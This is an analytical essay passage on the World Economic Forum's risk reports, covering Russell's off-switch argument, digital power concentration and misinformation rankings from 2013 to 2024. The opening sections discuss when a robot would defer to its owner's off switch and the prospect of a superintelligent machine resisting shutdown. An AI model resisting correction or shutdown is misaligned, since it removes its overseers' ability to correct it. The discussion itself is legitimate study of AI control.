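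Suppose a household robot is considering a plan. It estimates an 80% chance that its owner would value the plan at +10 and a 20% chance that the owner would value it at −20. Being switched off is worth 0.

- If the robot goes ahead, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- If it lets the owner decide, and the owner always stops bad plans and allows good ones, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does better by leaving the owner in control of the switch, because the owner knows something it does not. If it were certain that the plan was worth +10, it would gain nothing by deferring.

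Russell acknowledged that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that they differ from one another, so their behaviour is a poor guide to their values. If the owner in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than going ahead only when *e* is below one third. A robot that judges its owner too error-prone, or its own information good enough, has no reason to defer. The proposal therefore depends on the machine being uncertain in the right way, and Russell claimed only that it offered a "glimmer of hope".

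He expected commerce to help, because nobody would buy an assistant that booked employees into $20,000-a-night hotel suites or a robot that cooked the family cat. That is plausible for mistakes that customers can see, but companies have less commercial reason to prevent failures that would appear only once a machine was capable enough to resist correction.

### "Only a theoretical threat"

Davis and Philbeck concluded that superintelligent systems remained "for now, only a theoretical threat". This was correct in January 2017. Nobody had built such a system, and the predictions they cited for general AI ranged from the 2030s to never.

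The threat may still have required early action. If Russell was right that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off, its goals have to be aligned before it exists. The Forum's figures on weapons treaties also suggested that governments take decades to reach agreement. Davis and Philbeck partly accepted this argument, and wrote that it might be "morally obligatory" to consider how to avoid existential threats. But they spent most of the chapter on existing systems, and a business reader could easily have taken the conclusion to mean that existential threats could be left to philosophers.

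There was a case for the reports' emphasis on biased software and opaque decisions, which were already affecting people and gave regulators real examples to examine. To regulate superintelligence, they would have had to write rules for a machine whose design nobody knew. That is a good reason to postpone detailed regulation, but a weaker reason to postpone research.

### AI in the 2018 and 2019 editions

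The Global Risks Report 2018 moved further from superintelligence. It described a series of imagined shocks, which it stressed were not predictions. In one, simple algorithms called "AI weeds" would multiply, partly because programs increasingly write other programs, until they choked the internet. As with plastic in the ocean, nobody in particular would be responsible for clearing them up. Some governments might wall off their part of the network, and attackers might learn to use the weeds as weapons.

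The Forum also linked automation to economic development that year. Poor countries have traditionally grown richer by moving farm workers into factories, where people with few skills can produce much more. If factories need fewer and better-trained workers, poor countries may no longer be able to grow this way. In 2019 the Forum discussed how hackers could use AI. These dangers were more familiar than the one Russell had described, and businesses could start preparing for them without deciding whether machines would ever become more intelligent than people.

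## Digital power concentration and misinformation

Russell feared a machine with the wrong goals, but by 2021 the Forum's reports focused more on who controlled digital systems and the information passing through them. These worries call for different remedies, since breaking up a large technology company would not correct the goals of an AI system. Even a system that did exactly what its owner wanted could be dangerous if the owner was not accountable to anyone.

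The 2021 edition added digital power concentration to the survey. Misinformation was on the list in 2013, was later dropped, and returned in 2023, a year before it ranked first.

### The 2021 definition

The World Economic Forum defined digital power concentration as the holding of "critical digital assets, capabilities and/or knowledge" by a few individuals, businesses or states. The assets could be data or server farms, and the capabilities could include the computing power needed to train AI. The definition includes states, so it would cover a government that took over a country's networks as well as a private monopoly. The Forum's examples of the results were "discretionary pricing mechanisms", biased or absent oversight, and unequal access for private and public users.

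Discretionary pricing means the owner can charge what it likes, since customers have nowhere else to go. Without impartial oversight, no independent body can check the owner's conduct. Unequal access means some people, companies or public services get the technology on good terms, and others get it on bad terms or not at all. These are mostly the ordinary complaints against monopolies. The definition does not mention political influence, although chapters in the same edition treat it as one of the main dangers.

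The Forum added two related risks in 2021. Digital inequality covered unequal access to critical networks and technology, within or between countries, because of low investment, a lack of skills, poverty, government restrictions or cultural differences. The failure of technology governance covered the lack of globally accepted rules. Three of the survey's six technological risks were therefore new, and they concerned ownership, access or rules.

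### Likely, but less damaging

Respondents ranked digital power concentration sixth for likelihood, the highest of any technological risk. Only infectious diseases and four environmental risks ranked higher. Digital inequality was seventh and cybersecurity failure ninth. But digital power concentration was outside the top ten for impact, where the only technological risk was IT infrastructure breakdown, in tenth place.

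Respondents thought digital power concentration was probable but less damaging than a debt crisis or a shortage of natural resources. Doubt about whether power would become concentrated cannot explain the lower impact rank, because the impact question was about the damage if the risk occurred.

People probably judged digital power concentration to be likely but not catastrophic partly because it already existed. In 2020, a few companies dominated online shopping and communication, and people used their services every day. The definition of the risk encouraged this view because it included unfair prices, which are a modest harm compared with a pandemic.

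Respondents may also have counted the worst effects of digital power concentration under other risks. Someone who thought large platforms were dividing society could express this under the erosion of social cohesion, which was listed separately. The Forum's map of what drives the most concerning risks includes digital power concentration. Respondents could give it a modest impact score and still believe that it makes other dangers worse.

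Respondents did not agree on when digital power concentration would become a critical threat. The Forum listed the ten risks with the largest shares of answers for each of three periods up to ten years ahead, and digital power concentration was on none of the lists. Digital inequality was on the list for the nearest period, with 38.3% of respondents expecting it to become a critical threat within two years.

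### The pandemic year

The Forum collected these answers in September and October 2020, after COVID-19 had moved much of work, school and shopping online. It said it chose the new items partly because of trends the pandemic had started or worsened.

Digital inequality had become very visible. When workplaces and schools closed, 60% of adults lacked basic digital skills, according to the World Economic Forum. The share of students without a computer for schoolwork was 25% in China, 45% in Mexico and 65% in Indonesia. More than 87% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with less than 17% in low-income countries. In Britain, some poor households had to choose between food and an internet connection.

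The same closures helped the largest technology companies. Over the year to early January 2021, the five biggest increased their share of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to 23%. But 20% of US firms with fewer than 500 employees closed permanently between March and August 2020.

The pandemic probably raised concern about digital power, but respondents had never scored the item before, so there is no earlier rank to confirm the increase.

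### Algorithms and large platforms

The 2021 chapter on digital inclusion starts with programs that were helping with decisions people used to make themselves, such as diagnosing illness, choosing investments and predicting which American offenders would commit another crime. If the records used to build such a program reflect past discrimination, the program can repeat it on a larger scale. The Forum also mentioned "code ceilings", limits on the careers of employees whose work is managed by an algorithm.

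Cheap data and software also made manipulation easier. The World Economic Forum reported that the number of countries with organised social media manipulation campaigns rose by 150% between 2017 and 2019. False information could also lead to deaths. In Iran, more than 700 people died after a rumour that drinking highly concentrated alcohol would kill the coronavirus.

When digital power is concentrated, a few platforms can decide what much of the public sees. The Forum warned that they could confine political discussion to a handful of sites that can filter it. Users would also have little control over their data, since a company without serious competitors has less reason to offer better privacy.

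The chapter on markets argued that large technology companies would come out of the pandemic with more money to buy start-ups and enter industries such as healthcare and transport, while smaller firms would come to depend on them for data and infrastructure. AI could strengthen this advantage. The Forum wrote that the computing power behind a leading AI system had grown 300,000-fold since 2012 and was doubling every two months. At that pace, a 300,000-fold increase, or about 18 doublings, would take only three years, so the pace cannot have held for the whole period. Even a slower rate would leave few companies able to afford the most advanced systems.

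The Forum was wary of regulating large technology companies or breaking them up. The European Union had drafted rules with fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue, and both European and American politicians were considering break-ups. More competition could give users better terms, but the Forum warned that smaller companies might not serve poor or remote customers, which would worsen digital inequality. It also warned that authoritarian governments could use regulation as a pretext for seizing and censoring platforms. The risk of government abuse is a reason to be careful about who regulates. The concern about poor and remote customers is less persuasive, because a government can subsidise an unprofitable service without preserving a monopoly.

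The Forum argued that the effects of digital technology would depend on context, fairness and governance, "not algorithms, AI or machines by default", a position close to the opposite of Russell's argument about badly specified objectives.

### Digital power in 2022 and 2023

Digital power concentration was much less prominent in the 2022 results, although its definition had not changed. When the World Economic Forum asked which risks had worsened most since the start of the pandemic, only 4.3% of respondents chose it, ranking it 23rd of 37. Digital inequality ranked ninth, with 10.5%. Digital power concentration was also absent from the ten most severe risks and from the lists of leading threats over the short, medium and long term.

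Digital power concentration fell sharply from sixth place after 2021, but this may reflect a change in the survey questions rather than a drop in concern. In 2021 it ranked higher for likelihood than for impact. In 2022 the Forum no longer asked about likelihood and based its main ranking on severity, so respondents who were just as worried as the year before could have produced much the same result.

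The text of the 2022 edition also gave less attention to market power. Its chapter on digital technology was mainly about crime and security, including ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The Forum mentioned concentration only in passing, suggesting that governments might monopolise digital systems for geopolitical ends and imagining a case in which privately owned infrastructure and cryptocurrencies weakened governments' control over data and finance.

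Cybercrime ranked eighth over both two and ten years in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2023*, and was the only technological risk in either top ten. Digital power concentration was still on the survey's list, as the definitions reproduced by Marsh McLennan Agency show. The Forum's concern with control had shifted towards privacy. It warned that organisations could legally misuse personal information, even in well-regulated democracies, as they became better at analysing large datasets. It also expected AI and other new technologies to widen the gap between countries that could afford them and those that could not.

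### International efforts on AI risk

In the World Economic Forum's 2022 survey, respondents rated how far international efforts to reduce risk had progressed in 15 areas, and AI did worst. For AI, 20% thought such efforts had not started and 70% thought they were in early development. Only 9% considered them established and 1% effective. Large majorities considered the efforts on trade, international crime and weapons of mass destruction established or effective.

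The answer was fair, because no treaty on AI existed comparable to those on nuclear or chemical weapons. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had agreed principles on AI in 2019, but they were not binding.

Respondents were rating the progress of work on AI's risks, and someone can think that work has barely begun without thinking it urgent, so the result does not show that they thought AI especially dangerous. The question also did not specify which AI risks, so a respondent might have had monopolies, weapons or Russell's problem in mind. Still, the result rules out the explanation that technology ranked low because respondents believed governments had its risks under control.

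### Misinformation from 2013 to 2024

In the preface to the 2021 edition, the Forum traced its interest in false information to a 2007 pandemic scenario that included "infodemics", floods of rumour that make an outbreak harder to control. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013* (2013) gave the subject its first full treatment, in a chapter on "digital wildfires". According to the chapter, misleading or provocative information, whether intentionally so or not, could spread through social media so fast that it did its damage even if a correction followed quickly.

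The Forum's historical example was the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which some Americans mistook for news of a Martian invasion. Media historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. Recent cases were better evidence. In *Stamping out digital wildfires*, Siddiqi (2013) described attacks on centuries-old Buddhist temples in Bangladesh in September 2012, apparently set off by an offensive image tagged to a Buddhist boy's Facebook profile. Silicon UK's *World Economic Forum Warns Of “Digital Widlfire” Global Threat* quotes the chapter as placing misinformation "at the centre of a constellation" of risks that included terrorism and cyberattacks.

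The survey respondents were less concerned and did not rank "massive digital misinformation" among the top five of 50 risks for either likelihood or impact. It was then absent from the list for several years.

| Edition | Survey item | Category | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Massive digital misinformation | Technological | Outside both top fives |
| 2015 to 2022 | None | None | None |
| 2023 | Misinformation and disinformation | Discussed with technological risks | 16th of 32 over two years, outside the top ten over ten |
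| 2024 | Misinformation and disinformation | Technological | 1st of 34 over two years |

The Forum kept writing about misinformation in years when its survey had no separate item for it and respondents had to express the concern under another heading. In 2021 the nearest entry was "backlash against science", a societal risk. That year's expert council on frontier risks imagined young activists rising against elites while others used AI-powered social media to spread disinformation. In 2022 the Forum described criminals who had cloned a company director's voice to authorise a $35 million transfer, and warned that fabricated recordings could sway elections.

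Misinformation ranked 16th over the two-year horizon in 2023, according to BizPac Review's *World Economic Forum lists misinformation as a top risk threatening the world* (2023), though the headline overstates that rank. The World Economic Forum listed misinformation among the risks that respondents expected to become more severe over ten years. It then turned to "other technological risks", which suggests that it counted misinformation as one of them.

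*Disinformation Tops Global Risks 2024 as Environmental Threats Intensify* (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2024) reported that misinformation ranked first a year later. Both surveys ranked risks by severity over two years and their lists were of similar length, so this comparison is more reliable than most between editions. Respondents completed the 2023 edition's survey by 5 October 2022, eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. By the next survey, programs that could write convincing text were widely used, and several large countries, including India and the United States, were preparing for elections in 2024.

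In that survey, AI itself ranked near the bottom for the two-year horizon. Many respondents may have been worried in the short term that people would use AI to produce fakes, and recorded that worry under misinformation. It is impossible to tell from the rankings how many did so, because people also spread false stories without AI.

The Forum's proposed remedies changed little. In 2013 it hoped that social media users would develop responsibility and "healthy scepticism". In 2024, according to Insurance-Canada.ca, it suggested campaigns to teach people to recognise false information.

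### Technology, markets or media

A sceptic could object that none of these items is really about technology. Railways and oil companies also concentrated power, and governments dealt with them through competition law. The Forum's own definition of digital inequality lists mostly economic, social or political causes, and its historical example of misinformation was a radio play. On this view, the Forum labelled old problems as technological because they now happen on computers, which made its respondents look more worried about technology than they were.

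The Forum's category labels affect how many risks count as technological. Three of the ten most likely risks in 2021 were technological, but only cybersecurity failure would have been if the Forum had classed digital power concentration as economic and digital inequality as societal. The top risk of 2024, misinformation, would also not have counted as technological if it had been classed as societal. But respondents scored each risk separately, so a different label would not have changed any risk's rank.

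The case for the Forum's classification is that technology changed how these problems work. A platform can change what millions of people see by altering a single program, which no newspaper owner could do. The cost of computing power partly determines which companies can build advanced AI. Software can now write false stories, which can spread worldwide before anyone checks them.

That case is good for misinformation and reasonable for concentration. It is weak for digital inequality, since a family that cannot afford an internet connection mainly lacks money. Even where the label fits, a high rank for one of these items is poor evidence that respondents were concerned about AI itself. A respondent in 2020 could have ranked digital power concentration near the top while thinking only of online shopping.
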